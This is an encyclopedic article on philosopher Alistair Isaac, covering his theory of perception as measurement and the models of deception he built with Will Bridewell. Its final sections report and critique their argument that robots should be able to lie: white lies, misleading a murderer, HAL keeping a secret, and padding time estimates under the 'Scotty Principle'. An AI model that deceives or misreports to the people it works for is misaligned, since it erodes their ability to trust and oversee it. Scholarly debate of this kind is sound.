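# Alistair M. C. Isaac: career and work in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science

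## Education, academic posts and the doctoral thesis on perception

Alistair M. C. Isaac is a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh who works on perception, measurement and the sciences of the mind. Isaac's central idea, which goes back to a 2010 doctoral thesis, is that seeing a colour or feeling warmth is a way of measuring something, in much the same sense as reading a thermometer. Isaac has also written with the computer scientist Will Bridewell on deception by people and robots.

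The dates below come from Isaac's *Curriculum Vitae* of about 2012 and, for the later years, from his University of Edinburgh staff profile, *Alistair Isaac*.

| Years | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Harvard University | BA, East Asian Studies |
| 2004 | University of Houston | MA, Philosophy |
| 2008–2010 | Stanford's online high school | Instructor, history of science |
| 2010 | Stanford University | PhD, Philosophy (Symbolic Systems track) |
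| 2010–2011 | University of Michigan | Postdoctoral fellow, research consortium on causal learning |
| 2011–2013 | University of Pennsylvania | Postdoctoral fellow, working with Gary Hatfield |
| 2013–2019 | University of Edinburgh | Lecturer in Philosophy of Mind and Cognition |
| From 2019 | University of Edinburgh | Senior Lecturer |

The Edinburgh profile also lists Isaac as Postgraduate Director of the School of Philosophy, Psychology and Language Sciences, but this may be out of date. The profile is undated, and its newest teaching details are for 2021–22, when Isaac taught philosophy of science, introductory cognitive science, the philosophy of information and CogLab, a master's seminar on current cognitive science. CogLab still runs in 2026–27, but the University of Edinburgh course list for that year does not name teachers.

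### From Japanese novels to cognitive science

Isaac's Harvard thesis, *Information City*, dealt with evolution and perspective in three Japanese novels and won an undergraduate essay prize. Little in his first degree points towards the science of vision. The only visible link to his later work is the word "information" in the thesis title, which is weak evidence of a connection.

Isaac's master's thesis at Houston was titled *Rethinking Abduction: Connectionist Models of Common Sense*. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to its best explanation, as when someone sees a wet street and concludes that it rained. Connectionist models are networks of simple units, loosely based on neurons, that learn by changing the strength of the connections between them. Isaac also took courses in logic, computability and the neural basis of language, and left with a certificate in cognitive science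 as well as the degree.

At Stanford, Isaac followed the Symbolic Systems track, which draws on philosophy, psychology, linguistics and computer science to study minds and computers together. Isaac sat in on a version of the course "Minds and Machines" taught by the logician Solomon Feferman; Stanford later required undergraduates to take the course before declaring the major. Much of Isaac's other coursework was in formal methods, including proof theory, set theory and an audited course on the great ideas of probability with Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms. Isaac also took a core seminar in the philosophy of science with Michael Friedman and Thomas Ryckman. An individual study with Hannes Leitgeb on neural networks and nonmonotonic logic (logic in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion) returned to the theme of Isaac's Houston thesis.

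Some of Isaac's early publications grew from this training and have little to do with perception. Isaac and Tomohiro Hoshi wrote about agents who do not know where they are in time. Their 2011 paper, whose abstract is on PhilPeople, gives a method for converting a model of such an agent into an equivalent model in which all the uncertainty holds at a single moment. Isaac's first paper with Bridewell appeared the same year.

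The sources disagree about who supervised the doctorate. Isaac's CV lists Patrick Suppes and John Perry as co-chairs of the committee, with Ryckman, Kenneth Taylor and Diaconis as the other members. Stanford's catalogue record for the thesis, Isaac (2010), *The informational content of perceptual experience*, names the same five people but lists Suppes and Taylor as primary advisors and Perry among the remaining advisors. Isaac's old page at the University of Pennsylvania agrees with the CV, and Isaac later dedicated a paper to Suppes and Perry, "the former for the carrot, the latter for the stick." Suppes's influence on the content is plain, since the thesis applies measurement theory to perception and Suppes co-wrote the standard treatment of that theory, *Foundations of Measurement*.

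### Perception as measurement

Isaac argues in the thesis that experiences inform us about the world by measuring it, and writes in the abstract, "I mean this quite literally." On this view, an experience measures the world much as a thermometer measures temperature.

A reading of 30° is a representation, a state that stands for something else, here the temperature of the air, more or less accurately. *Structural realism for secondary qualities* (Isaac 2014) develops the thesis's view at length and divides a measurement into three parts: a measured space (the temperatures the air could have), a measuring space (the numbers) and a procedure that links the two (hold a tube of mercury against the thing and read off the height). Hotter things push the mercury higher, and higher mercury gets a larger number, so the numbers preserve the order of the temperatures. A mapping that preserves chosen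 relations in this way is a homomorphism. If order is the only relation that matters, the mapping *f* from things to numbers must satisfy *f*(*a*) ≥ *f*(*b*) whenever *a* is at least as hot as *b*. This condition allows two different things to share a number.

To assign numbers to the heights of the mercury in a thermometer, somebody has to choose a zero and a unit, a step Isaac calls calibration. Fahrenheit and Celsius are two calibrations of the same instrument, related by the formula F = (9/5)C + 32, so 86°F is 30°C. Only features that are the same on both scales give us information about temperature. If it is 100°F in Houston and 50°F in Anchorage, Houston seems to be twice as hot, but in Celsius the temperatures are 37.8° and 10°, which have a different ratio. Ratios between differences do stay the same. If Houston warms from 90°F to 100°F while Anchorage warms from 45°F to 50°F, Houston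 has warmed by twice as much on either scale. Isaac calls the features that stay the same representational structure, and the others artifactual.

Colour scientists arrange all the colours that a person can experience in a three-dimensional figure, the colour solid. Lightness runs up the middle, hue runs round it, and saturation, roughly the vividness of a colour, increases outwards. In *Quantifying the subjective*, Isaac (2013) explains why colours cannot be ordered along a single line. A rich orange is redder than a pale yellow, but the yellow is lighter than the orange, and neither ordering can be derived from the other.

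Experimenters work out distances in the colour solid by asking people to compare and match colours, so its shape describes how experiences relate to one another. This matters to the argument because a set of experiences can serve as a scale only if it has a structure of its own, which researchers can establish before they ask what it measures. The real numbers, likewise, had their order before anyone marked them on a thermometer.

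Isaac gives different accounts of what the colour solid measures. The obvious candidate is a surface's reflectance, the share of light it sends back at each visible wavelength. In the thesis abstract, Isaac calls the solid a scale for the surface properties of objects, but also writes that colour experiences measure the possible mixtures of wavelengths in light. These differ because the light that reaches the eye depends on both the surface and the light source. In the 2014 paper, Isaac concludes that the solid typically measures a property of surfaces, but leaves open whether that property is reflectance or something chemical or ecological. Isaac also claims in the thesis that colour words get their meaning from the solid and not directly from surfaces. This is meant to explain why people can use the same vocabulary for green grass and for a forest floor that only looks gold where the sun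 falls on it.

The philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed a way to identify colours with properties of surfaces. He rolled a surface's reflectance curve into a cylinder and sliced the cylinder with the flat plane that best fits the curve. The cut is an ellipse whose height, tilt and compass direction correspond roughly to lightness, saturation and hue. In *Prospects for Naturalizing Color*, a paper drafted during the doctorate, Isaac (2009) replied that the same surface looks different in colour beside different neighbours. Specifying standard viewing conditions does not rescue the proposal, because a cloth of finely woven blue and yellow threads looks striped from close up and uniformly green from further away, and it can meet the standard conditions at both distances.

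Isaac kept half of Churchland's programme, the search for a mapping between the space of experiences and some space of properties in the world. He also required a detailed causal account of how the mapping comes about. In the thesis's terms, the mapping is the scale, and the causal account includes the scale's calibration.

### Natural signs and natural measurement

Isaac needed an account of natural information to explain what a single experience indicates, because a scale alone does not settle this. Natural information is what one state of the world indicates about another without anyone intending it. Isaac distinguishes two kinds. A natural sign links one state to another, as smoke is a sign of fire. Natural measurement links a whole range of possible states to another range, as the directions of a shadow correspond to the positions of the sun, or the heights of a mercury column to temperatures.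 An experience of vermilion is a sign of cinnabar, the red mineral that painters once ground for the pigment. The space of colour experiences as a whole is a case of natural measurement.

Because appearance depends so much on context, an experience of vermilion is a sign of many things besides cinnabar. Isaac therefore defines the total content of a sign as a vector, a list with one entry for each state of the world that the sign could signify. Each entry is the logarithm of that state's probability given the sign.

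| State of the world | Probability beforehand | Probability given the vermilion experience | Its base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinnabar in daylight | 1/16 | 1/4 | −2 |
| Tomato in daylight | 1/2 | 5/8 | −0.68 |
| White cloth under a red lamp | 7/16 | 1/8 | −3 |

The content of the experience is the vector (−2, −0.68, −3). The entry would be 0 for a state that the experience made certain and minus infinity for a state that it ruled out. Isaac calls the definition naturalistic because it uses only probabilities and does not appeal to what anyone means or to what the experience is for.

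### The problem of perceptual error

The same neutrality makes it hard to explain how an experience can be wrong. *The Contents of Perception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that an experience conveys that a thing has certain features, and that in an illusion the thing lacks some of them. But in the example, the content already includes the white cloth, with an entry of −3. If the cloth turns out to be the cause of the experience, a less likely state has occurred, but the experience isn't wrong. Any theory that builds content out of what a sign indicates has to account for error.

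The most popular solution, teleosemantics, appeals to evolution. On this view, a mental state represents whatever its evolved function ties it to, and it is in error when it fails in that function. The standard example is a frog that snaps at a small dark pellet. If the state that triggers the snap has the function of detecting flies, it has misrepresented the pellet as a fly. Isaac objects that biologists disagree sharply about how to assign functions from evolutionary history, which makes function a poor foundation for a theory of content.

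Isaac proposes different replacements in the two abstracts of the thesis. In the one in Stanford's catalogue, the content of an experience, in the ordinary sense, is the state that it represents most effectively out of all those it indicates. An error is a case where something else caused the experience. Information theory is supposed to supply the measure of effectiveness, but the content depends on which measure is used. In the example above, the content is the tomato if the most effectively represented state is the most probable one. If it is the state whose probability the experience raises most, the content is cinnabar, since its probability goes up fourfold and the tomato's by only a quarter. The same experience of the tomato is therefore accurate on the first measure and an error on the second. Isaac seems not to have kept this version, and by 2014 held that it is a mistake to pair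 particular experiences with particular properties at all.

Isaac went on to develop the other replacement, which appears in the abstract on the CV. A dress may look one colour in sunlight and another under fluorescent light. On Isaac's view, both appearances can be correct, because the change of light has recalibrated the scale. The apparent error comes from comparing the two readings as though they were on the same scale. In the 2014 paper, Isaac compares this to someone who hears that it is 50° in Anchorage and 11° in Saskatoon and decides that Anchorage is warmer, without noticing that the first figure is in Fahrenheit and the second in Celsius. The paper also discusses the old experiment in which a person cools one hand, warms the other and puts both into the same lukewarm water. The water feels warm to the cooled hand and cool to the warmed one, and Isaac maintains that both sensations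 may be correct, since each represents the water's temperature relative to that hand's baseline. Isaac therefore holds that perception gets relations between things right, not their intrinsic qualities, and calls this position structural realism.

This account explains error rather than just renaming it, because the error itself is not the only evidence for recalibration. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo found with a thermometer that well water is colder in winter than in summer, although it feels warmer in winter. An instrument with a different calibration can therefore reveal the shift in our own. For colour, Isaac points out that scientists cannot predict how a surface will look from the light reaching the eye alone. Their models also need the level of illumination, and the more elaborate ones need the surroundings. The account can also be tested, since it implies that judgements about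 which of two things is warmer should be correct when the context is held fixed.

Illusions within a single view are harder for Isaac's account to explain. In the Munker illusion, which Isaac had used against Churchland, two patches with identical reflectance, seen at the same moment and in the same light, look different in colour because of the colours around them. Isaac can answer that calibration varies from one part of a scene to another, and colour models that include surroundings give this some support. But then people make the mistake of comparing across calibrations whenever they look at two things side by side, not just occasionally, as when someone remembers how a dress looked outdoors. And if every mismatch counts as a new calibration, it is hard to see how any experience could be wrong.

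Differences between people raise the same worry. *Perceptual Variation and Structuralism*, a later paper by another philosopher, begins with the challenge of deciding whose perception is accurate when ordinary observers see the same lemon as slightly more or less green. Isaac could treat the observers as separately calibrated instruments, like the two hands in the water. That is plausible for small differences, but much less so for someone whose eyes are diseased.

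A cracked thermometer is faulty, rather than unusually calibrated, because it no longer does what its maker intended. Perception has no maker to set such a standard. Isaac comes close to this problem in a footnote to the 2014 paper. Some philosophers argue that a full theory of measurement must include the intentions of the scientist who designs the procedure. Isaac sets the issue aside, but remarks that for the senses the counterpart of those intentions would be "something like selective evolutionary pressures". Teleosemantics relies on these same pressures.

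According to the University of Pennsylvania page, the thesis accounts for perceptual error without appealing to purposes or functions (teleology). That claim seems right for the dress and the bucket of water, but doubtful for hallucinations and damaged senses. Isaac is more careful in the thesis abstract, where he writes that "most" perceptual errors are inaccuracies and that their source is "almost always" context.

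## How the work with Will Bridewell began, and their models of deception, 2011–2014

Isaac's first paper on deception, *Recognizing Deception*, appeared in November 2011, with Will Bridewell as lead author. It proposed a way for a computer to track what the people it talks to believe and want, so that it could recognise a lie and respond sensibly. Their second model, from 2014, distinguishes lies from several other kinds of misleading or mistaken speech.

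### An overlap at Stanford

Bridewell finished a PhD at the University of Pittsburgh in 2004 and then worked with Pat Langley as a research scientist at Stanford until 2009, according to *Will Bridewell, Ph.D*, his entry in Academic Tree, a database of academic mentors. His thesis was about how a program can revise a scientific theory when the data contradict it. He and Langley went on to write programs that build scientific models. *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery* (Bridewell and Langley 2010) describes one that builds models to explain how quantities change over time and uses background knowledge to rule out those that scientists would find implausible.

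Isaac was a Stanford doctoral student for much of this period and took Langley's course on reasoning and learning in cognitive systems. From 2005 to 2008, Isaac coordinated the cognitive science lunches at the university's Center for the Study of Language and Information, which also housed Langley's laboratory (Devlin 2006, *Annual Report for H-STAR for FY 2005–2006*). Isaac and Bridewell probably met there, but neither seems to have published an account of how the collaboration began. The earliest trace of it may be Isaac's July 2011 conference talk on a "computationally plausible" approach to attributing mental states. By then Isaac had moved to Michigan, and Bridewell to Stanford's centre for biomedical informatics, which may be why their examples are medical.

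The papers do not list individual contributions, but Isaac's and Bridewell's earlier work gives some idea of them. Bridewell and Langley's *A Computational Account of Everyday Abductive Inference* (2011) presented AbRA, a program that explains what it observes. AbRA picks one belief to focus on, finds the rules that mention it, and applies the rule that connects best with its other beliefs, filling any gaps with assumptions. Given that Ann has a fever, AbRA may apply the rule that someone with a fever and a cough has flu, and so assume that she has flu and an unreported cough. If it is also given that Bob has a cough and works on the same project as Ann, it concludes that both have flu.

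Bridewell and Langley also tested AbRA on 100 cases in which it had to infer someone's plan from a list of actions. It named the right overall plan in 70% of cases when it had the whole list, and in 11% when it had only the first quarter. But it could not notice and repair contradictions among its beliefs, or represent what other agents believe and want, and a program needs both abilities to catch a liar.

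Besides the master's thesis on abduction, Isaac had written with Hoshi about games whose players are unaware of some possible moves and games in which players make mistakes. Such work requires a precise way to describe how a situation looks to each person in it.

The US Office of Naval Research supported AbRA and both deception papers under the same award. Isaac's fellowship from the McDonnell Foundation also helped pay for the 2011 paper, and the US National Science Foundation helped pay for the 2014 one.

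### A patient who asks for Vicodin

Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the capacity to represent other people's beliefs and goals as different from one's own. Using this capacity is called mindreading, and the 2011 paper describes a way for a computer to do it.

Logicians often represent information as a set of possible worlds, and each new fact eliminates some of them. Bridewell and Isaac considered this impractical for a program that has to reply in real time. They also pointed out that much work in this tradition assumes whatever people announce is true. Their framework stores what another person believes only when it comes up in conversation, and otherwise assumes that the person agrees. If a doctor thinks that a patient has a cold and the patient thinks it is flu, the doctor's model of the patient needs just two entries, "has flu" and "does not have a cold". The belief that the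 patient is ill carries over by default.

They took this default from ViewGen, a program that Ballim and Wilks described in 1991. An earlier paper, *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature*, had applied the same idea to lies. Suppose a system believes that Mark is here and that David knows it. If David says that Mark isn't here, the system cannot conclude that David believes this, but it can conclude that David wants the system to believe it. This works only if the system already has a view about what David believes, but Bridewell and Isaac wanted to model a listener who starts out trusting and becomes suspicious during the conversation.

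In their main example, a patient in an emergency department complains of a terrible headache, says he is allergic to Tylenol, and adds that Vicodin really helped last time. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol). Vicodin combines acetaminophen with the narcotic hydrocodone, so someone allergic to Tylenol should not be able to take it.

A naive doctor believes everything the patient says. She has no model of the patient's mind, because she doesn't need one if all statements are true. She plans to give Vicodin, then works out that the patient must be allergic to it, which leaves her with two conflicting beliefs. She might prescribe ibuprofen to be safe, but she can't represent the possibility that the patient lied.

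A sceptical doctor has heard from a nurse that the patient is an addict who often comes in for narcotics. She keeps the patient's statements separate from her own beliefs. Her model of the patient includes the patient's goals, and these contain a model of the doctor as the patient would like her to be, one who believes in the headache, the allergy and the benefits of Vicodin. By reasoning from this imagined doctor's point of view, she finds that the imagined doctor would prescribe Vicodin, and so learns what the patient is trying to get her to do. She still has to decide which of the statements to accept.

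Most people are neither this trusting nor this suspicious. The third doctor begins like the naive one and reaches the same contradiction, which she could resolve by dropping one of the conflicting beliefs, changing her plan, or concluding that the patient is deceiving her. Bridewell and Isaac suggest that she should look for an ulterior motive, which a speaker may have if several unrelated goals could explain what he says. Vicodin relieves pain, as Tylenol does, but it can also intoxicate, so the patient may have such a motive. They add that the doctor needs the contradiction as well as a possible motive, since a doctor who suspected everyone with something to gain would be paranoid.

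Once the doctor suspects a lie, she moves the patient's claims out of her own beliefs and into the nested model:

| | While she trusts the patient | After she suspects a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Her own beliefs | The patient has a headache, is allergic to Tylenol, does well on Vicodin and is allergic to Vicodin | The patient is seeking drugs |
| Her own plan | Give Vicodin | Recommend a rehab clinic |
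| The patient's goal, as she sees it | None, since she has no model of the patient | To get intoxicated |
| What the patient wants her to believe | None | The patient has a headache, is allergic to Tylenol and does well on Vicodin |
| What the patient wants her to do | None | Give Vicodin |

Her goal of treating the patient does not change, because it came from her job and not from anything the patient said. Rehab is a new way to achieve it.

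Bridewell and Isaac contrast this with a conversation in which the patient claims an allergy to Advil and asks for Motrin. Both are brands of ibuprofen, so the contradiction is the same. But neither drug is a narcotic, and the patient has no apparent ulterior motive, so the doctor can conclude that the patient has mixed up the names or misremembered an allergic reaction.

The comparison also exposes a weakness in the rule. The first patient could have mixed up the names just as easily, since many people don't know what is in Vicodin. The doctor suspects only the first patient, and only because of what the drug could be used for. The model doesn't account for how common lying and confusion are. It also moves the headache along with the other claims, although nothing has contradicted it. Isaac and Bridewell point out in the 2014 paper that a patient who wants Vicodin for illicit purposes may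 really be in severe pain.

The last case in the 2011 paper concerns a mother who makes up her daughter's illness, a condition called fabricated or induced illness, or Münchausen syndrome by proxy. The girl has seen three doctors and had sinus surgery twice. An examination finds nothing wrong, but the mother insists that her daughter is ill and asks for an X-ray. As in the Vicodin case, the doctor keeps the beliefs that the examination supports and moves the mother's claims into a nested model, but here no motive is apparent. The doctor can infer that the mother wants an unnecessary test, use this to reach the diagnosis, and only then conclude that she has been deceiving everyone. In the Vicodin case, the doctor suspected deception first and worked out the patient's problem from it.

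### FIDE and the conversation at the water cooler

In *Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (2014), Isaac and Bridewell named their second model the Framework for Identifying Deceptive Entities, or FIDE. Like their 2011 model, it represents agents inside agents, each with beliefs and goals. A nested agent inherits the beliefs of the agent that contains it, but no longer inherits that agent's goals.

The example is a short exchange at an office water cooler. Jones has heard that Smith will become a vice-president, and Pratt replies that this is what you get for sucking up to old man Bartleby, the boss. Jones believes that Smith earned the promotion (*P*), and Pratt's remark amounts to not(*P*).

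If Jones decides that Pratt is mistaken, he adds not(*P*) to the beliefs he attributes to Pratt, which blocks the default that Pratt agrees with him. If he decides that Pratt is lying, he leaves those beliefs unchanged, so that Pratt inherits *P*. He then adds to his model of Pratt the goal that Jones believe not(*P*). In FIDE's notation this is (B Jones (G Pratt (B Jones not(*P*)))), where B stands for "believes" and G for "has the goal that".

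Pratt may also have no idea why Smith got the promotion. Jones cannot represent this by leaving *P* out of his model of Pratt, because the model would then inherit *P*. Isaac and Bridewell therefore introduce an ignorance operator, ig(*P*), which blocks inheritance in the same way as not(*P*). The operator covers only ignorance that people are aware of, so FIDE cannot represent someone who has never thought about the question.

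The last ingredient is a standing norm, a default rule of conversation that everyone is presumed to follow. Isaac and Bridewell call such norms "ethical goals". The one they use, *T*, is the goal of saying something only if you believe it, which they take from the philosopher Paul Grice. If an agent ranks another goal, *X*, above *T*, then *X* defeats *T* and is by definition an ulterior motive. A car dealer who cares more about selling the car than about the truth has an ulterior motive even when everything he says about the car is true.

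Jones's two main questions about the remark are now what Pratt believes and whether Pratt has an ulterior motive. Isaac and Bridewell use the answers to distinguish seven kinds of speech.

| Kind of speech | What Pratt believes, according to Jones | Ulterior motive? | What Pratt might be doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Smith earned the promotion | Yes | Stirring up a rivalry between Jones and Smith to improve his own chances |
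| Misspeaking | Smith earned it | No | Saying something he did not mean to say |
| Bullshit | He has no idea, and does not care | Yes | Trying to seem well informed |
| Ignorance | He has no idea, but does care | No | Fishing for what Jones knows |
| Paltering | Smith did not earn it | Yes | Using a truth to mislead Jones |
| False belief | Smith did not earn it | No | Repeating a conclusion he drew from misreading Smith's chats with Bartleby |
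| Pandering | Any of these | Yes | Telling Jones what he thinks Jones wants to hear |

"Bullshit" here has the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. The distinctions matter because Jones should respond differently in each case. If Pratt is mistaken, Jones can show him the evidence that Smith deserved the job. That evidence would not sway a bullshitter, who only wants to keep his story consistent. If Pratt is lying, Jones needs to find out why.

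Pandering needs a deeper model than the others. Isaac and Bridewell's table links it to what Pratt thinks Jones believes, but they later give a better analysis, in which it depends on what Pratt thinks Jones *wants* Pratt to believe. A politician who tells a rally in Detroit that Michigan has beautiful trees is pandering if he says it because he thinks the audience wants him to believe it, though he may well believe it too.

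The table's row for paltering does not fit Isaac and Bridewell's example. According to the table, Pratt believes that Smith did not earn the promotion. In the example, Pratt knows that Smith did earn it, but truthfully mentions Smith's flattery of Bartleby to make Jones conclude that Smith didn't. If not(*P*) is that wrong conclusion, Pratt doesn't believe it, and by the table's definitions he is lying. If not(*P*) is the literal statement that Smith flatters Bartleby, Pratt does believe it. But then *P* would be the claim that Smith does not flatter Bartleby, and nothing suggests that Jones believes that. Isaac and Bridewell acknowledge that the literal and implied meanings have to differ here, but the table represents only one proposition. A program would have to store both meanings and record that Pratt believes the first and rejects the second.

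The row for ignorance has a problem too. Pratt is ashamed of not knowing why Smith got the promotion, so he asserts something he doesn't believe in order to draw out what Jones knows. Isaac and Bridewell say he has no ulterior motive, because he cares about the truth. But they define an ulterior motive as a different goal placed above *T*, and Pratt has such a goal, although he is nothing like a bullshitter. The definition seems to need a distinction between caring about the truth and speaking truthfully.

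### Why ulterior motive replaced the intent to deceive

In the 2011 paper, Bridewell and Isaac accepted a definition of lying that includes an intent to deceive. Three years later they dropped this requirement and said a lie requires only that the speaker contradicts his own belief and has an ulterior motive. They did this partly because philosophers disagree about whether liars must intend to deceive. For instance, someone can lie to one person in order to fool another who is eavesdropping. An earlier logical account of deception by Sakama and colleagues had relied on the assumption that liars want their hearers to believe them, and Isaac and Bridewell wanted a model that didn't depend on how that dispute was resolved.

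They also thought that the intent to deceive usually serves a more important goal, which the hearer may need to know. An emergency doctor can turn a patient away once she knows that he is lying about his need for Vicodin. A family doctor may have to find out why he is lying, because he needs a treatment programme if he is an addict but not if he is a dealer. Bullshit is another reason to prefer the broader idea, since bullshitters may not want to make anyone believe anything false.

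The drawback is that "deceptive" now covers people who mislead nobody. Suppose a dealer truthfully tells a buyer that a car's wheels are in good condition. The buyer cares about nothing else, and the dealer would have said the same if the wheels were worn out. Under FIDE, this counts as paltering. Isaac and Bridewell could reply that the dealer is still untrustworthy, and that a buyer would want to know this before asking the next question. That is a good reason to be wary of the dealer, but it does not make the statement deceptive.

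Polite lies are also difficult for the 2014 model, because *T* is the only norm it represents. A friend who praises bad singing out of kindness has put kindness above *T*, and so counts as having an ulterior motive. In their 2018 blog post *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac counted politeness, brevity and relevance as standing norms alongside truthfulness, and an ulterior motive became a goal that a speaker ranks above the standing norms. The dealer who puts the sale above honesty still has an ulterior motive, but the friend does not, having only ranked one norm above another.

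### Representing a lie and detecting one

Neither paper reports a working program or an experiment. In the 2011 paper, Bridewell and Isaac call implementing the framework an "obvious" next step, and suggest AbRA as the reasoner because deductive systems handle contradictions badly. The 2014 paper works through false belief, lying and pandering in detail and leaves most of the other kinds "as an exercise for the reader".

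FIDE represents what Jones thinks at a single moment, and has no rules for matching Pratt's remark to a row in the table. Isaac and Bridewell offer a rough method instead. Jones should first discard explanations that the setting makes unlikely, such as bullshit from a witness in court, and decide how much he needs to know before he can act. He then checks for a recognisable pattern, such as pandering, and asks about Pratt's motive and beliefs. If he still can't decide what to do, he makes an assumption about the missing motive or belief and repeats the process. They admit that this is "far from a well defined computational procedure".

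Isaac and Bridewell claim that FIDE's features are both necessary and sufficient for a mindreading system to detect deception. Their examples support a weaker claim, that a system needs something like these features to *represent* the difference between a lie and an honest mistake. Jones can write down both possibilities in FIDE and still not know which is true. Isaac and Bridewell themselves say that bullshit is particularly hard to detect, because the bullshitter's motive could be almost anything.

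Later researchers have built on some of the same ideas. A contribution to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) models a deceiver and an interrogator who reason about each other's minds, and cites Isaac and Bridewell's later work on why machines need mindreading. Its definition of deception includes an ulterior goal but restores the intention to make someone believe a falsehood. *AVCORP* (2026) sorts 37 tactics, from honest mistakes to outright lies, by how the speaker handles information and by the speaker's social goals. It uses them to generate dialogues in which an investigator sees what the players say but not which tactic they are using. Jones is in the same position at the water cooler, but the 2014 paper has no comparable test of whether FIDE would help him.

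## The argument that robots need to deceive, 2017–2018, and the replies

Isaac and Bridewell built their models of 2011 and 2014 to help a computer recognise deception. In their 2017 chapter "White Lies on Silver Tongues: Why Robots Need to Deceive (and How)", in the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*, they argued that a robot should also be able to deceive.

### From catching lies to telling them

In the abstract on PhilPeople, Isaac and Bridewell argue that social robots, meaning robots that deal with people in everyday settings, have to detect and evaluate deceptive speech, or malicious people will manipulate them. They also argue that much technically deceptive speech does some social good, and that robots will fit into society only if they take part in "this market of constructive deceit".

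Catching lies and telling them require much the same abilities. In an October 2017 interview that both men gave to Gizmodo, Bridewell listed three: a theory of mind, the ability to represent ulterior motives, and the ability to represent standing norms. If a car dealer says that high mileage shows a car will last, a robot can catch the lie by reasoning backwards from the remark to the dealer's knowledge that high mileage is a bad sign and desire to make a sale. To tell the same lie, the robot would reason forwards from the belief it wants the buyer to hold to a remark that might produce it.

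A robot that can catch lies already has most of what it needs to tell them, but this is no reason for it to lie, just as a bank clerk's knowledge of how notes are forged is no reason for the bank to forge them. The case for deceptive robots has to rest on the claims that deceit is useful and that robots can't fit in without it.

*Robot Betrayal* (Danaher, 2020) recounts one of the chapter's examples, in which a friend asks what you thought of their poem and you answer that they must have worked hard on it. This avoids the question without saying anything false, and preserves the friendship. According to Tech4Future's summary, Isaac and Bridewell think that whether a deceptive remark is ethical depends on its goal, not on whether it is true. They therefore see no conflict between building robots that can deceive and building robots that understand social norms.

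### Isaac's examples, and Bridewell's

Isaac told Gizmodo that "deception" is a loaded term because people mostly use it for acts they disapprove of. If the word just means an act intended to misdirect someone or create a false belief, he said, deception is everywhere. People compliment a colleague's haircut whether or not they like it. Isaac said he might claim to care about the sports team a colleague supports, because what matters is showing interest in the colleague.

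His best-known example is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills members of its crew. HAL alone knows the real purpose of the mission and has to keep it secret. On Isaac's reading, HAL turns on the crew because "it wasn't programmed how to lie". A computer that knew how to lie could have kept the secret until the ship reached Jupiter. HAL might also have refused to discuss the subject, but that would have shown the crew that it was hiding something.

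Isaac uses another example to argue that a robot may have to lie to satisfy Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm, and the second requires it to obey human orders. If a murderer demands to know where his intended victim is, a robot that can lie may send him the wrong way, while one that cannot lie can at best stay silent. This is a good reason not to make lying impossible for robots, but it does not show that they should lie about something like a haircut. The robot also has to identify murderers correctly, or it will misdirect someone who is only looking for a friend.

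The interviewer found the idea of a lying machine without consciousness frightening. Isaac replied that consciousness itself doesn't matter. If it makes human liars safer, he argued, it does so by letting them feel empathy and question what they are about to do, and a robot with a component that served the same function would be "just as safe (or scary)". A lying robot's safety would then depend on that component, which none of the three abilities on Bridewell's list provides. A robot could represent beliefs, motives and norms well and still be unable to judge whether a lie was wrong.

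Isaac also denied that deceptive robots would be a bad starting point for AI. He said that a simple artificial agent can develop into a powerful one that is "friendly" to humans only if it is an integrated member of human society, which requires the ability to lie in socially positive ways.

He added that the powerful AI of the movies was "a heck of a long way" off, and that even slightly more sociable robots were a distant goal. AI has advanced much faster than this suggests, and by 2026 language models could make the small talk Isaac had in mind, though usually without a robot's body. Robots have changed less. Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, in *RoboLeaks* (2025), still write that robots "cannot deceive in the human sense" and can only run behaviours that mislead people. Isaac defended the chapter again in a University of Edinburgh podcast, which Chartable's *Should robots lie to us?* describes.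 His 2025 papers on PhilPeople concern measurement and conscious experience, not language models.

Bridewell's answers in the Gizmodo interview are more practical. He recommends the "Scotty Principle", named after the *Star Trek* engineer, of tripling the estimated time for a complex task. This makes the engineer look good and protects the supervisor from plans that a small delay would ruin. He points out that Ash, the murderous android in *Alien*, withholds information but does not lie to the crew about the mission, whereas the much-loved R2-D2 of *Star Wars* lies to Luke Skywalker. Bridewell also says that nobody is forced to believe a robot, since listeners weigh a statement by its source, context and content.

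### When politeness outranks truth

In March 2018 Bridewell and Isaac explained their theory in two posts on the Brains blog. In the first, they added politeness to the standing norms. They treat the norms as a ranked list of goals, and a speaker tries to satisfy as many of them as possible. In this post, the friend who praises bad singing is named Alistair. The singer, Will, believes him and auditions for *American Idol*, where the judges laugh until they cry. Either Alistair can't tell good singing from bad, or he ranked politeness above truthfulness. If he otherwise has good taste in music, the polite lie is the better explanation.

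Bridewell and Isaac reserve the term "deception proper" for speech with an ulterior motive. This is a problem for the 2017 argument, because most of the examples that make deceptive robots sound appealing don't meet that definition. Alistair has no ulterior motive, so he is not deceiving Will in the strict sense, and neither is a robot that praises an ugly haircut to be polite. The car dealer does deceive in the strict sense, but nobody wants a robot like that.

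They can reply that polite lies create false beliefs, so they are still deceptive in the broader sense Isaac gave in the interview. This may be why they used the word "technically" in their abstract. But then their conclusion is only that robots should sometimes put tact above truth, which is more modest than the chapter's title. The murderer is a harder case. Lying to him is deception proper if saving a life is an ulterior motive, but not if it is a standing norm, and the posts contain no test to tell the two apart.

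### Political arguments about the wrong thing

The same gap affects the second post, in which Bridewell and Isaac discuss political arguments where the two sides talk past each other. People may disagree about facts, about norms or about how to rank norms. Bridewell and Isaac suggest that some arguments make no progress because the parties argue about one of these when they actually disagree about another.

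In their first example, Andre complains over dinner that the liberal media have published biased pictures of the crowd at the president's inauguration. His sibling Iman replies that the numbers show a smaller crowd than usual. Andre answers, "Those are your facts, not mine." He may be following norms such as loyalty to his political group or coherence among his beliefs, even though the dispute looks factual. If giving up those norms would disrupt his beliefs more than rejecting a number would, Bridewell and Isaac think it is rational for him to reject the number. They think it is irrational to expect a single fact to change someone's whole ranking of norms.

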